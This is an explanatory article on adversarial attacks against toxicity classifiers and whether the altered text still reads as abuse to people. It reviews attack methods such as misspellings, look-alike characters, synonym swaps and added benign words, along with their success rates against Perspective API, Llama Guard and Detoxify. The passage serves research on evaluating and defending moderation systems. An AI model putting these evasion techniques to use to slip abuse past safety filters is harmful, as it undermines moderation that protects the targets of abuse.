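# Whether perturbed toxic text stays toxic to human readers

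## Toxicity classifiers, altered text and what counts as a successful attack

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that labels or scores text by how abusive it is. Publishers and social networks use these models to hide comments, to sort the queue for human moderators, or to prompt commenters to reconsider before posting. People who want to get abuse past a classifier alter their wording. Since at least 2017, researchers have done the same to measure how easily the models fail. They take a text that a classifier flags, change a few letters or words, and check whether it is still flagged.

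Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, write that edits to toxic text can push leading classifiers close to zero accuracy. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, report that their attack, ToxicTrap, succeeded more than 98% of the time in one setting. How bad this is for moderation depends on whether people still read the altered text as abuse, and a classifier's output cannot show this. If the edit removed the insult, the classifier was right to let the text through.

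### Scores, and the raters behind them

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the sort that makes people leave a discussion, and lists other attributes that the service scores separately, such as insult, threat and profanity. Each score is between 0 and 1. According to the service's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub question, it represents how likely a reader is to perceive the attribute in the comment.

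Human readers are part of the definition because their ratings label the training data. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that between 3 and 10 people rated most comments in one large release, and that if 7 out of 10 found a comment toxic, a model might learn to predict 70%. The comments, about 2 million of them, came from Civil Comments, a platform that closed in 2017. In Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*, which draws on the same archive, the label is the fraction of raters who considered the comment toxic. Turning that fraction into a yes-or-no label requires a cut-off. Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation*, another version of this data, sets it at 0.5, which makes about 8% of the comments toxic.

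Other collections are similar. Perspective API lists a set of roughly 160,000 Wikipedia comments that 5,000 crowd-workers rated. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the service, trained on 38 million records labelled by human annotators.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set in which half the texts are toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven readers in ten would object. They also found that the public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, while the raters' instructions require only one of the two. Researchers who turn the score into a label mostly choose their own threshold, often without reporting it.

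A toxicity label summarizes how a group of people judged a text. Saying that a classifier mislabeled an altered text is therefore a claim about how people would judge it. The original text's ratings cannot establish this, because the raters never saw the altered version.

### Ways of altering a text

In this literature the original abusive text is the seed text, and the change to it is a perturbation. Perturbations come in a few families:

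- **Misspelling and look-alike characters** change how a word is written, by dropping, adding or swapping letters or by substituting a symbol of similar shape, so that the model no longer recognises a word that a person can perhaps still make out.
- **Word replacement** puts another word in the place of the original, usually a synonym from a thesaurus or a candidate that a language model proposes.
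- **Added text** leaves the abuse standing and surrounds it with harmless words that pull the overall score down.
- **Changed layout** keeps the letters and alters the spacing, punctuation or line breaks.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) also lists paraphrase of the whole sentence, which is word replacement on a larger scale. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding a single affectionate word lowered toxicity scores more than any other attack. Look-alike characters are a problem outside English too. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests them in Chinese on twelve general-purpose language models acting as moderators, and examines whether errors arise in reading the altered character, recovering the intended word, or judging the text.

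Character edits and word replacements rest on different assumptions about the reader. TextAttack's guide *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* classifies attacks by whether the altered text is meant to look like the original or to keep its meaning. Character edits assume that the reader will recognize the original word despite the odd spelling, while word replacements assume that the reader will take the new word in the same sense as the old one. Either assumption can be false for a particular text.

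Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues reported an early attack in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They lowered Perspective's scores by misspelling abusive words or putting punctuation between their letters. Five years later, Lees and colleagues described a different Perspective model that handles disguised text better, though they say work to improve it is ongoing.

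Perspective is still in service in early December 2026, but its last day is December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rerun an old attack against it. Reruns were already an unreliable check because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of one well-known set of prompts in which around 10,000 unchanged prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way.

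### The attack loop

Researchers rarely make these edits by hand. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), an open-source library that implements many published attacks, divides an attack into four parts. The goal function defines what the classifier's output must become. The transformation generates candidate edits. The constraints are automatic rules that a candidate must satisfy, such as a minimum similarity to the seed text. The search method determines which edits to try and in what order, because trying every combination would take far too long.

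ToxicTrap, a typical example, starts with a toxic text that the classifier already flags. It masks each word in turn and ranks the words by how much masking them shifts the classifier's output. For the top word it generates substitutes, which in the recommended version are character edits plus the 20 words closest to it in a numerical map of word meanings. It discards any candidate that changes more than 10% of the words, replaces a word with a different part of speech, or has a similarity to the original below 0.84, as measured by a sentence encoder (a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers). It prioritises the remaining candidates that raise the classifier's benign score. If the label flips to benign, the attack stops and counts as a success. If not, it moves on to the next word until it runs out of permitted changes.

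The goal itself is short. Write F for the classifier, x for the seed text, x′ for the altered text and b for the benign label. The attack succeeds when

F(x) ≠ b and F(x′) = b.

An attack succeeds when the classifier labels the seed text toxic and the altered text benign. For classifiers that can assign several labels at once, such as insult and threat, Bespalov and colleagues require the altered text to receive the benign label and none of the toxic ones.

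This condition refers to the classifier twice but never to a human reader. Only the constraints can help ensure that readers still find the altered text toxic, and they measure how similar the two texts are, which is only a proxy for toxicity.

The search method makes this gap matter more. Ranking words by their effect on the score will tend to put the insulting word first, at least when the classifier works well, so the attack starts with the word that carries the abuse. A harmless substitute will satisfy the goal at least as well as an unfamiliar insult, and most ordinary words are harmless. Only the constraints keep the search from using the easiest solution, which is to remove the toxicity.

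### Attack success rate

The standard summary figure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. TextAttack's guide gives an example with a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier already gets 43 of the 200 reviews wrong, so the attack skips those. It attacks the remaining 157 and changes the classifier's answer on 128.

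128 / 157 = 81.5%

The classifier still labels 29 of the 200 reviews correctly after the attack, so its accuracy under attack is 14.5%. The calculation is the same for toxic text, except that every seed text is toxic and an attack succeeds only if it changes the classifier's label from toxic to benign.

Such a figure depends on its denominator. Dividing the same 128 by all 200 reviews would give 64%. The denominator is different for transfer attacks, where researchers build altered texts against one classifier and then try them on another. In *TaeBench*, a large-scale example, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 attack recipes against three models of their own, filtered the output, and tested other toxicity classifiers on the result. Their attack success rate is the share of all these texts that a classifier labels benign, including texts whose originals it would have missed.

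Comparing attack success rates with miss rates on unaltered text can make a large difference. On altered texts derived from Wikipedia comments, attacks on OpenAI's moderation service had a success rate of 21.68%, but the service also missed 24.10% of the unaltered toxic comments. For Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, the rate rose from 43.83% on unaltered comments to 77.22% on altered ones, and for the open-source classifier Detoxify it rose from 9.14% to 36.20%. The edits therefore seem to have weakened Llama Guard and Detoxify considerably, with no measurable effect on OpenAI's service on this material. The comparison is rough because the altered texts all came from seed texts that another classifier had caught. Those may be more blatantly toxic than the rest, which would make the edits look less effective than they are.

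### Two successes, one mistake

This arithmetic doesn't take the wording of the altered text into account. Zhu and colleagues print examples of that text. In one, "Because Sword is an imbecile!" becomes "Because Sword is an knucklehead!" The classifier flags the first sentence but passes the second. The new sentence has a grammatical error, and "knucklehead" is perhaps a little milder than "imbecile", but it still insults Sword.

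In the other, the seed text describes Facebook as a place where "sophomoric idiots" post examples of their stupidity. The attack replaces "idiots" with "organisations" and "stupidity" with "achievements". The result is a dull remark about corporate self-promotion, with "sophomoric" as a faint jibe. The classifier labels it benign, and Zhu and colleagues agree that it is no longer toxic. Both changes replace a noun with a noun, so a part-of-speech rule would allow them.

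Each case satisfies the formal goal and adds one to the count of successful attacks. The classifier has made a mistake only in the first. Separating them takes a third condition. If H(x′) is the label that human readers give the altered text, a valid example must satisfy

F(x) ≠ b, F(x′) = b and H(x′) ≠ b.

Most papers call altered texts adversarial examples if they meet the first two conditions, whether or not anyone has checked the third. Bespalov and colleagues, for instance, describe ToxicTrap as a method that generates toxic texts. One of their printed examples is a tweet that uses a swear word to criticize a band's arena tour. One version of the attack replaces the swear word with "lousy", and another replaces it with "wild", which could be read as praise.

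Annotators judged 88.53% of a sample of Zhu and colleagues' unfiltered output to be toxic, so these cases don't mean that attacks produce mostly harmless text. But you can't tell from a success rate alone how many of the successful attacks produced text that is still toxic.

There is also a practical reason to let human readers judge whether an attack succeeded. Someone who sends abuse wants the target to understand it, so an edit that gets a message past the filter by making it harmless or unintelligible defeats the sender's purpose. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) argue that if nobody perceives an altered hate speech message as hateful, its effect on people is negligible, whatever label the model gives it. A platform that tried to catch such messages would be training its classifier to flag benign text.

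Researchers who study text attacks have nonetheless generally done little checking with human readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed fifteen papers that introduced attacks, on toxicity and other subjects. Three had no human evaluation, two did not report the number of participants, and eight used between two and six participants.

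## Deciding what must survive the edit

A test of altered text has to start with a decision about what the edit must leave intact, because a text can pass one check and fail another. Researchers who show altered text to human readers check different things. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, twelve of the fifteen research teams checked whether readers still gave the text its original label. Three asked whether it looked suspicious, three asked about grammar, and one asked about meaning. The choice also affects the results. When Morris and colleagues tightened the meaning and grammar rules on one attack, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

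### Five properties a reader can judge

| Property | Question for the rater | What the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Is this text toxic, under the classifier's own definition? | Altered text only |
| Meaning preservation | Do the changes preserve the meaning of the original? | Both texts |
| Readability | What words did the writer intend? | Altered text only |
| Grammaticality | Do the changes introduce grammatical errors? | Both texts |
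| Naturalness | Could a person plausibly have written this, internet spelling included? | Altered text only |

Raters need a definition of toxicity, and definitions differ. Zhu and colleagues gave their annotators one that covers hate speech, harassment and threats, but also propaganda and sexually explicit material. Politely worded propaganda would count as toxic under that definition, but Perspective API could reasonably give it a low score. If the raters and the classifier use different definitions, some of the classifier's apparent errors will only reflect that difference.

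Many studies measure meaning preservation by asking how similar the two texts are. Morris and colleagues advise against this because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. They prefer to ask raters how strongly they agree that the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and they require an average of at least 4 ("agree").

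Readability is harder to ask about directly. Dyrmishi and colleagues had readers rate how clear a text's meaning was, from "not clear" to "very clear", but a reader can be confident and wrong. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a misspelling attack that turns "dumb" into "dub", which is a clear word but not the intended one. Asking raters to write down the words they think the writer intended would catch this.

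Grammar matters less for online comments, which often contain errors before any perturbation. It is therefore more useful to count only the errors that the edit introduced. Morris and colleagues prefer to count these with grammar-checking software because grammar follows rules.

Text can be natural without being grammatical. An insult typed in a hurry can break several rules of grammar and still obviously be written by a person. Zhu and colleagues' definition of naturalness allows for this by accepting "internet language" that would be incorrect in standard English. Dyrmishi and colleagues use "naturalness" to cover suspiciousness, grammar, clarity and whether readers can pick out the changed words. Naturalness results from two papers may therefore be measurements of different things.

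### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort the requirements on an attack's output into four categories and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

Semantics constraints require the altered text to keep its meaning, so changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" fails. Grammaticality constraints rule out "Shall I compares thee". Overlap constraints limit how many characters may differ, often by counting insertions, deletions and substitutions. A version with "5umm3r's" and a badly garbled "compare" fails on overlap, even if a patient reader could work it out. Non-suspicion constraints require the text to look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and is passable grammar, but it fails because "gonna" looks out of place in a line of Shakespeare.

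Toxicity is not one of the four constraints. Morris and colleagues rely on semantics to preserve the correct label, reasoning that texts with the same meaning should get the same label. They acknowledge exceptions, such as the task of telling modern English from Shakespeare's, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Toxicity is often an exception too, because it depends on how a person says something as well as on what they say.

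Not every attack has to satisfy all four constraints. Morris and colleagues argue that the right set depends on the attacker's situation. Their example is a person who distributes illegal copies of a PDF, whose readers know the document has been altered and don't care as long as it still says what it should. A student trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker, by contrast, needs the text to stay grammatical.

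The PDF case adapts an example from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which concerns machine-learning security in general. In the original, someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with odd cropping or a large border. Gilmer and colleagues contrast this with a person who posts compromising images of someone to harass them. The people who see those images are neither accomplices nor opponents, but the victim must still be recognisable. Abusive text is closer to the harassment case, because its target doesn't want to cooperate but the insult still works if the target understands it.

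### When meaning and toxicity come apart

Gilmer and colleagues also distinguish two demands on an attacker. The attacker may have to preserve the content of a particular starting example, such as a photograph of one person, or may be free to use any input with the right kind of content, such as a picture of any cat. Meaning preservation is a demand of the first kind, while toxicity preservation is closer to the second, because the altered text must be abusive but need not make the same accusation as the seed text.

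The two can diverge, as with this seed text from Zhu and colleagues' data: "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!"

| | Still toxic | No longer toxic |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning kept** | "We have incompetent fools running Seattle and this state!" | "We have underqualified people running Seattle and this state!" |
| **Meaning lost** | "We have thieving crooks running Seattle and this state!" | "We have capable geeks running Seattle and this state!" |

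Only "capable geeks" is real attack output. The other three are illustrations.

"Incompetent fools" passes both a meaning test and a toxicity test, and "capable geeks" fails both. The other two phrases pass only one test each. "Underqualified people" makes much the same complaint without the name-calling, so it passes the meaning test but not the toxicity test. A study that relied on the meaning test would count a benign label as a classifier error, even though the phrase expresses an ordinary political opinion. "Thieving crooks" is still toxic, but it fails the meaning test because it replaces a charge of incompetence with one of dishonesty. The same study would discard it, although a classifier that labels it benign has missed real abuse.

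These two errors push the total in opposite directions. Let b be the share of altered texts that keep the meaning but lose the toxicity, and c the share that lose the meaning but stay toxic. Then

meaning preservation rate − toxicity preservation rate = b − c.

If b and c were both 10%, the two rates would be identical, but the meaning test would still be wrong about one text in five. Similar rates therefore don't show that one test can replace the other. Researchers would have to compare the two tests' results on each text.

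The "underqualified people" cell is also where raters are most likely to disagree, because it is unclear how much of an insult is part of its meaning. One rater may read "idiots" as a claim about competence, which the edit keeps, while another may think the whole point of the sentence is contempt, which the edit removes. Asking raters directly about toxicity avoids this problem.

### Does the text have to look natural?

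Researchers disagree about whether an altered text should count as a success if it looks odd. Zhu and colleagues say it shouldn't, because a language model can easily detect unnatural text. Le and colleagues also require "stealthiness", meaning that defence software and human examiners are unlikely to spot the text as machine-made and remove it. They think this matters most to someone who posts in bulk. Their attack, ANTHRO, takes its misspellings from about 18 million sentences that people wrote online, whereas other attacks generate them by rule.

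Le and colleagues have evidence that some machine-made edits are easy to undo. In one test, DeepWordBug, a rule-based attack, fooled a toxicity classifier on 56% of the toxic comments. Converting look-alike characters back to ordinary letters before classification reduced that to 4%.

This shows that software can reverse a fixed substitution of characters, which is different from the substitution looking odd to a person. Naturalness helped edits survive on average, but it was a poor guide to which ones would. Only 7.1% of the offensive misspellings that TextBugger, an attack that imitates typing errors, can generate appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments, against 55.7% for ANTHRO. By that measure, most of TextBugger's misspellings are unnatural. Yet with every clean-up step running, including a spelling corrector, its success rate in the same test fell only from 76% to 73%,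 while ANTHRO's fell from 72% to 65%. Across all the tests, the spelling corrector reduced TextBugger's success by an average of 14.7% and ANTHRO's by 7.5%.

The argument from human examiners is weaker when the text is abuse, because an examiner who can read the insult will remove it however natural it looks. Looking natural matters much more to someone writing a fake review or a phishing email, who needs the reader not to notice anything wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who also require naturalness, illustrate the requirement with a phishing email in awkward English. For abuse, bulk posting is a better reason to care about naturalness, because a peculiar style repeated across hundreds of messages could give away the accounts behind them.

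Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that edits to abusive text need not be imperceptible, because someone who sends abuse wants to get past the filter and convey the offensive meaning, and has no need to hide that the text is altered. Their first priorities are fooling the detector, preserving the malicious meaning and keeping the number of attempts low. Small edits and good writing come second. Their example is a crude joke about a toaster. A published word-replacement attack changes "toaster" to "wassailer", which ruins the joke. An edit in the style of real users breaks up the swear word and adds a few peaceful words at the end, which leaves the joke intact.

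Chen and colleagues also built an attack from simple edits of this kind. It fooled a classifier of hateful tweets 72.4% of the time, with an average of 18.5 queries. TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms and tries to keep the text similar and grammatical, succeeded 10.4% of the time with 78 queries. So an attacker doesn't need polished text to fool a classifier. It is less certain whether real abusers behave this way. Chen and colleagues compiled their list of edits from user posts, practitioners' experience, research papers, competition reports and, as they acknowledge, their own intuition. They also accept that spam and fake news work better when well written.

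Chen and colleagues have the better case on abuse. If a reader understands an insult and the classifier labels it benign, the classifier has made a mistake, even if the spelling looks strange. Removal by other defences is a real concern, but researchers can test for it by running those defences on the altered text, which is more reliable than asking readers whether the text looks human. Requiring naturalness can also discard toxic texts. Annotators found 88.53% of Zhu and colleagues' unfiltered sample toxic but only 79.63% natural. If both figures describe the same texts, at least 8.9% were toxic but unnatural.

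But the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Le and colleagues found that people stretch words out ("diiirty"), hyphenate them and put capitals in the middle. Much of this would count as natural under Zhu and colleagues' definition. Requiring naturalness also doesn't prevent the opposite error, since the sentence about capable geeks running Seattle reads well.

### Measuring suspicion

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) is the most detailed work on how altered text strikes readers. It defines suspiciousness as a reader's awareness that someone may have modified a sentence. This is a looser standard than imperceptibility, which comes from research on images. An altered image can look identical to the original even side by side, but anyone who has both versions of a text can see the change.

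Earlier studies had asked readers to choose between "human" and "computer-altered". Tonni and colleagues used a five-point scale, from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the sentence and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate about 3,000 sentences one at a time. Some sentences were originals, and the rest came from four attacks. The workers knew that a program had altered some sentences to fool another system. No worker saw two versions of the same sentence.

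| Source of the sentence | Mean suspicion (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 2.05 |
| Alzantot (word replacement) | 2.23 |
| TextFooler (word replacement) | 2.24 |
| Pruthi (misspelling) | 2.55 |
| BAE (word replacement by a language model) | 2.68 |

Sentences from all four attacks averaged below 3, the point of uncertainty, so on average readers leaned towards thinking a person had written the text. The share of altered sentences that count as suspicious depends on the cutoff. If only scores of 4 and 5 count, the share is 27%, compared with 17% for the originals. If every score above 1 counts, it is 71%, compared with 61%. The gap is ten percentage points either way, so the rate for altered text means little without the rate for the originals.

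Readers often disagreed, with all three raters giving the same score to only 43 of 315 sentences. Expectations also had some effect. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group that most of the sentences were altered, the mean score rose from 2.35 to 2.60, although the order of the attacks stayed the same. Suspicion had almost no relation to eleven automatic measures of how closely a sentence matched its original, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.02. An attack that enforces a high similarity score may therefore still produce text that looks altered.

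Tonni and colleagues then trained a model to predict suspicion and used it as an extra constraint on TextFooler. In 18 of 23 pairs, most readers picked the constrained version as the more human. The researchers didn't ask in either follow-up survey whether the sentence still expressed the same opinion of the film, so the results show that an attack can be made to look less suspicious, but not whether its output is valid.

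Their only task was deciding whether an English sentence from a film review is positive or negative, which doesn't resemble judging toxicity. The applications they have in mind are fake reviews and phishing. The scale would transfer easily to abusive comments, but the scores probably wouldn't, because odd spelling stands out in a film review, while readers of an angry comment thread may attribute it to the writer.

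### Matching the criterion to the claim

A workable rule is to require whatever would make the claim false if the edit destroyed it, and nothing more.

| Claim | What must hold | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier mislabelled these texts | Toxicity | Readers judge the altered text alone |
| An abuser can get a particular message past the classifier | Toxicity and meaning | Readers also compare it with the seed text |
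| Small edits are enough to fool the classifier | Toxicity and overlap | Readers judge toxicity; software counts the changed characters |
| The attack would work on a platform with other defences | Toxicity, and evasion of those defences | Run the defences first, then ask readers about what gets through |
| The altered texts resemble what abusers write | Toxicity and naturalness | Ask readers, and search real comments for the same spellings |

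Toxicity appears in every row because each claim is about abuse that a classifier missed. Readability has no row of its own, since readers who recognise a text as abusive have understood enough of it. It is still worth measuring because, when readers call a text harmless, their transcriptions show whether they missed the insult or read it correctly and still found it harmless. Grammaticality is absent because insults rarely depend on correct grammar. It would belong in the table if the claim were about text that has to pass as careful prose, such as the plagiarised paper that Morris and colleagues use as an example.

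## How each kind of edit can lose the insult

When an edit misspells an insult, readers have to work out which word the writer intended, and the insult is lost if they can't or if they settle on a different word. An edit can also replace the insult with another correctly spelled word. Readers take that word as it stands, so the insult is lost if the new word isn't insulting.

A comment can stay toxic after losing one insulting word. If an edit garbles "dumb" in "you dumb, pathetic idiot", the rest of the sentence is still insulting. The failures below matter most in short comments where the abuse depends on a single word.

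### Scrambled letters

In September 2003 a message spread online claiming that Cambridge University research had shown that the order of the letters inside a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge found no such research there and traced the idea to a 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham.

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tested the claim by tracking the eye movements of 30 University of Durham students as they read 80 sentences. The researchers had swapped letters in every content word of five letters or more, about 40% of all the words.

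| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered comprehension questions accurately, but half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. The slowdown hardly matters for toxicity, since readers still see the insult, just a moment later. The words they never worked out matter more. These were probably a few among hundreds, but a reader who can't work out the only insult in a comment will not see any abuse.

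Replacing letters in a word makes it harder to read than reordering them does. Rayner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which look-alike letters inside a word ("pncblem") doubled reading time, dissimilar letters inside it ("prkylem") tripled it, and dissimilar letters at the beginning ("fyoblem") quadrupled it. Comprehension suffered in every case except "pncblem". In the Durham experiment, even the most disruptive reordering multiplied reading time by only about 1.6. A scrambled word still contains all its letters, so the reader can rearrange them, whereas replacing letters removes some of the information needed to identify the word.

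Davis points out that the 2003 message was unusually easy to read. Most of its short words were intact, its swaps mostly involved neighbouring letters and kept the sound of the word, and its content was predictable. The same rule, keeping only the first and last letters in place, can also turn "manslaughter" into "magltheuansr", which is close to unreadable.

Many common insults are short, which limits how much scrambling can change them. "Idiot" has three inner letters to rearrange, "dumb" has two, and "fool" can't change because its inner letters are identical. The Durham experiment didn't scramble four-letter words, so it provides no direct evidence about "dumb" or "scum".

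Some attacks scramble a toxic word but keep its first and last letters in place. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) shuffles the middle letters in groups of three, so that no letter moves far. One of its altered comments calls a man a "trerorist", which almost all readers will recognize as "terrorist".

Le and colleagues are more pessimistic about scrambles. They give "gabrage" for "garbage" as an example of a misspelling that may distort the meaning. This seems too strict, because the edit swaps two neighbouring letters inside a fairly long word and doesn't create another word. In the Durham experiment, swaps inside the word hindered readers the least. Le and colleagues make a better point when they argue that readers understand "republikan" because it sounds like the original, which "gabrage" doesn't. Still, a reader who sees "this article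 is gabrage" is unlikely to miss the insult.

### When the misspelling is another word

A misspelling can also produce a different word. Deleting a letter turns "moron" into "moon" and "dumb" into "dub", and swapping the inner letters of "liar" produces "lair". Nothing in the spelling of "moon" suggests an error, so the reader can recognize the insult only from the rest of the sentence.

When an edit accidentally produces another real word, readers can often recover the insult from context if the new word doesn't fit. "Only a moon would believe this" makes no sense as written, so most readers will look for a similar word that does. "You are a lair" is easy for the same reason. But if an edit changes "that was a dumb version of the song" to "that was a dub version of the song", the reader has no reason to look for an insult, because dub is a style of reggae and the new sentence makes sense.

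Context also helps less when an edit alters several words at once. Davis quotes the sentence "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could be about sherpas with pitons and plates or shapers with points and pleats. Each scrambled word would be easier to work out if its neighbours were intact, so an attack that is allowed to change many words can remove the clues readers need.

Psychologists have studied a related mistake, in which readers take a correctly spelled word for a more common one that looks like it. In *Word Misperception, the Neighbor Frequency Effect, and the Role of Sentence Context*, Slattery (2009) tracked people's eyes as they read words such as "birch", which differs by one letter from the more common "birth". The results suggest that readers sometimes see the common word instead, depending strongly on whether it fits what they have just read.

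Harris, Rich and Rigby, in *Contextual constraint and lexical competition*, cite an experiment in which people read sentences aloud. When the preceding text favoured the common word, people said it in place of the rare one 6% of the time. They made the opposite mistake 1% of the time. Such a misreading may last until something later in the sentence contradicts it. In their own experiments, Harris and colleagues also found signs that readers slow down after such a word, before any contradiction appears, perhaps because the two words are still competing.

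If the same bias applies to altered insults, collisions should hide the insult more often when the accidental word is more common than the insult. "Moon" is far more common than "moron", so readers have little reason to suspect another word. An edit that turns a familiar insult into an obscure word might not hide it, because some readers would see the insult anyway. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used ordinary sentences with no disguised insults.

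Whether a reader sees the insult also depends on their experience. Kurita and colleagues note that "duck" can be either an ordinary word or a disguised swear word. People who have seen the disguise many times will recognize it at once, while others may think the word refers to the bird. An attack that takes its misspellings from a list of words is especially likely to create this ambiguity. One of the edits in Kurita and colleagues' attack replaces a toxic word with the most similarly spelled entry in a vocabulary list.

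### Look-alike characters and changed layout

A look-alike character removes a letter but leaves its shape, more or less. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, measured how many such changes readers can tolerate. Their program, VIPER, goes through a text and replaces each character with a fixed probability. It can draw its replacements from three sources:

- The easy set has one replacement for each letter, which is the same letter with an accent or similar mark.
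- The description-based set contains characters whose official description names the same letter, some of which look quite different from it.
- The image-based set contains whichever characters have the most similar pixels, even if they are really other letters.

Six university employees and students with native or near-native English then tried to write out the original sentences. Each condition had 60 to 120 sentences, with replacement probabilities from 20% to 80%.

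Accents made almost no difference. The annotators reproduced 75% of the accented sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones. Their errors on the unaltered sentences were mostly typing slips and the wrong kind of quotation mark. With the other two sets, errors rose steadily as more characters changed, but even when 80% of characters were changed, annotators recovered at least 93% of the characters on average. The image-based replacements were the hardest, probably because they can turn one letter into another, such as "h" into "b", and can disguise numbers and punctuation.

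Accuracy of 93% on characters can mean lower accuracy on words. If errors were independent, readers would get a five-letter word right only about 70% of the time (0.93⁵). In practice, errors probably cluster in a few difficult words, which would leave more of the others intact. Whether the text stays toxic depends on whether readers recover the insult, and Eger and colleagues didn't measure how often they do. Their sentences were about topics such as factory shutdowns and share prices.

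VIPER also spreads its changes evenly, whereas an attack on a toxicity classifier tends to concentrate them on the insult. Replacing all five letters of "idiot" in a 100-character comment changes only 5% of the characters, so a limit on the share of characters changed would allow it even if the insult had become unreadable.

Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, studied single words instead. They hired 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them two altered versions of the same word side by side, without the original. The workers chose the more legible version, or said that both were equally legible or that neither was legible. The researchers started with 7,600 common words and collected judgments on more than 21,000 pairs. They made the comparisons harder in each round to find where words stop being legible. Where three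 workers judged the same pair, all three agreed 49% of the time and at least two agreed 93%.

The share of letters replaced was a poor guide to legibility. Seth and colleagues predicted legibility from that share and from how far down the list of look-alikes each replacement came. Their predictions were right for 68% of the altered words, compared with 51% for answering "legible" every time and 87% for a model trained on images of the words. Which letters change, where they are and what replaces them evidently matter too.

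The workers saw each word without a sentence around it, so Seth and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound on legibility in context. That is reasonable for words that are hard to make out, but not for collisions, because the workers never had to write down the word they saw and a confident misreading would have counted as legible. Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words because of this problem. Their example is "man" altered to "ban", which looks like an ordinary word to anyone who hasn't seen the original. They also left out swear words and slurs, to spare the workers.

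The two teams disagree about VIPER's description-based replacements. Seth and colleagues find them very hard to read when most of the characters have changed, but Eger's annotators coped well at 80%. Eger's annotators may have done better partly because their job was to decipher each sentence, and they had whole sentences to work with. Someone scrolling through comments can move on instead. But people tend to look closely at messages about themselves, so the target of abuse may read it more like an annotator than like someone scrolling past.

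Seth and colleagues also ran these edits against Detoxify. VIPER's accents, which readers hardly notice, barely affected it because its preprocessing strips most accents. Harder replacements did lower its performance, including ones that a legibility model had classified as legible. So a readable edit can still cause a classifier to make a mistake, but the edits that succeed may be less readable on average than all the edits an attack tries, so readers need to judge the successful ones.

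Changes to layout keep every letter in order, so the text is usually still easy to read. But Davis cites evidence that mixing capitals and small letters slows reading substantially, and a misplaced space can move a word boundary, turning "you have no wit" into "you have now it".

### Replacement words

The substitutes in word-replacement attacks are usually called synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked whether this is accurate. They began with an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but the attack pools them all. For example, "recommend" can mean to praise something or to push for it. In "I highly recommend it", it has the first sense, so "commend" fits, but the attack may also choose "urge".

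Among 26,600 word replacements in altered news stories, about 20% were synonyms for the original word in the sense the story used, and 75% were synonyms for a different sense of it. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

Replacing a word with a synonym can lose the insult because many insults also have an innocent meaning. A "jerk" is an unpleasant person or a sudden pull, so an attack that doesn't distinguish the two meanings could turn "you are a jerk" into "you are a jolt". The result is nonsense, and a classifier would be correct to label it benign.

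Other attacks look for substitutes in a word embedding, the numerical map of word meanings that ToxicTrap also uses. It places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. "Good" and "bad" both describe films, meals and weather, so they can be close together. "Idiots" and "organisations" can both appear in sentences about who runs a city or posts on Facebook. Closeness shows that two words can fill the same slot in a sentence, not that they mean the same thing or are equally rude. A language model that predicts a missing word has the same weakness, because praise and criticism both fit "the acting is ___".

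Chiang and Lee tallied the top 30 substitutes that three such methods suggest for a word. BERT, a language model, can suggest replacements with the original word either hidden or visible.

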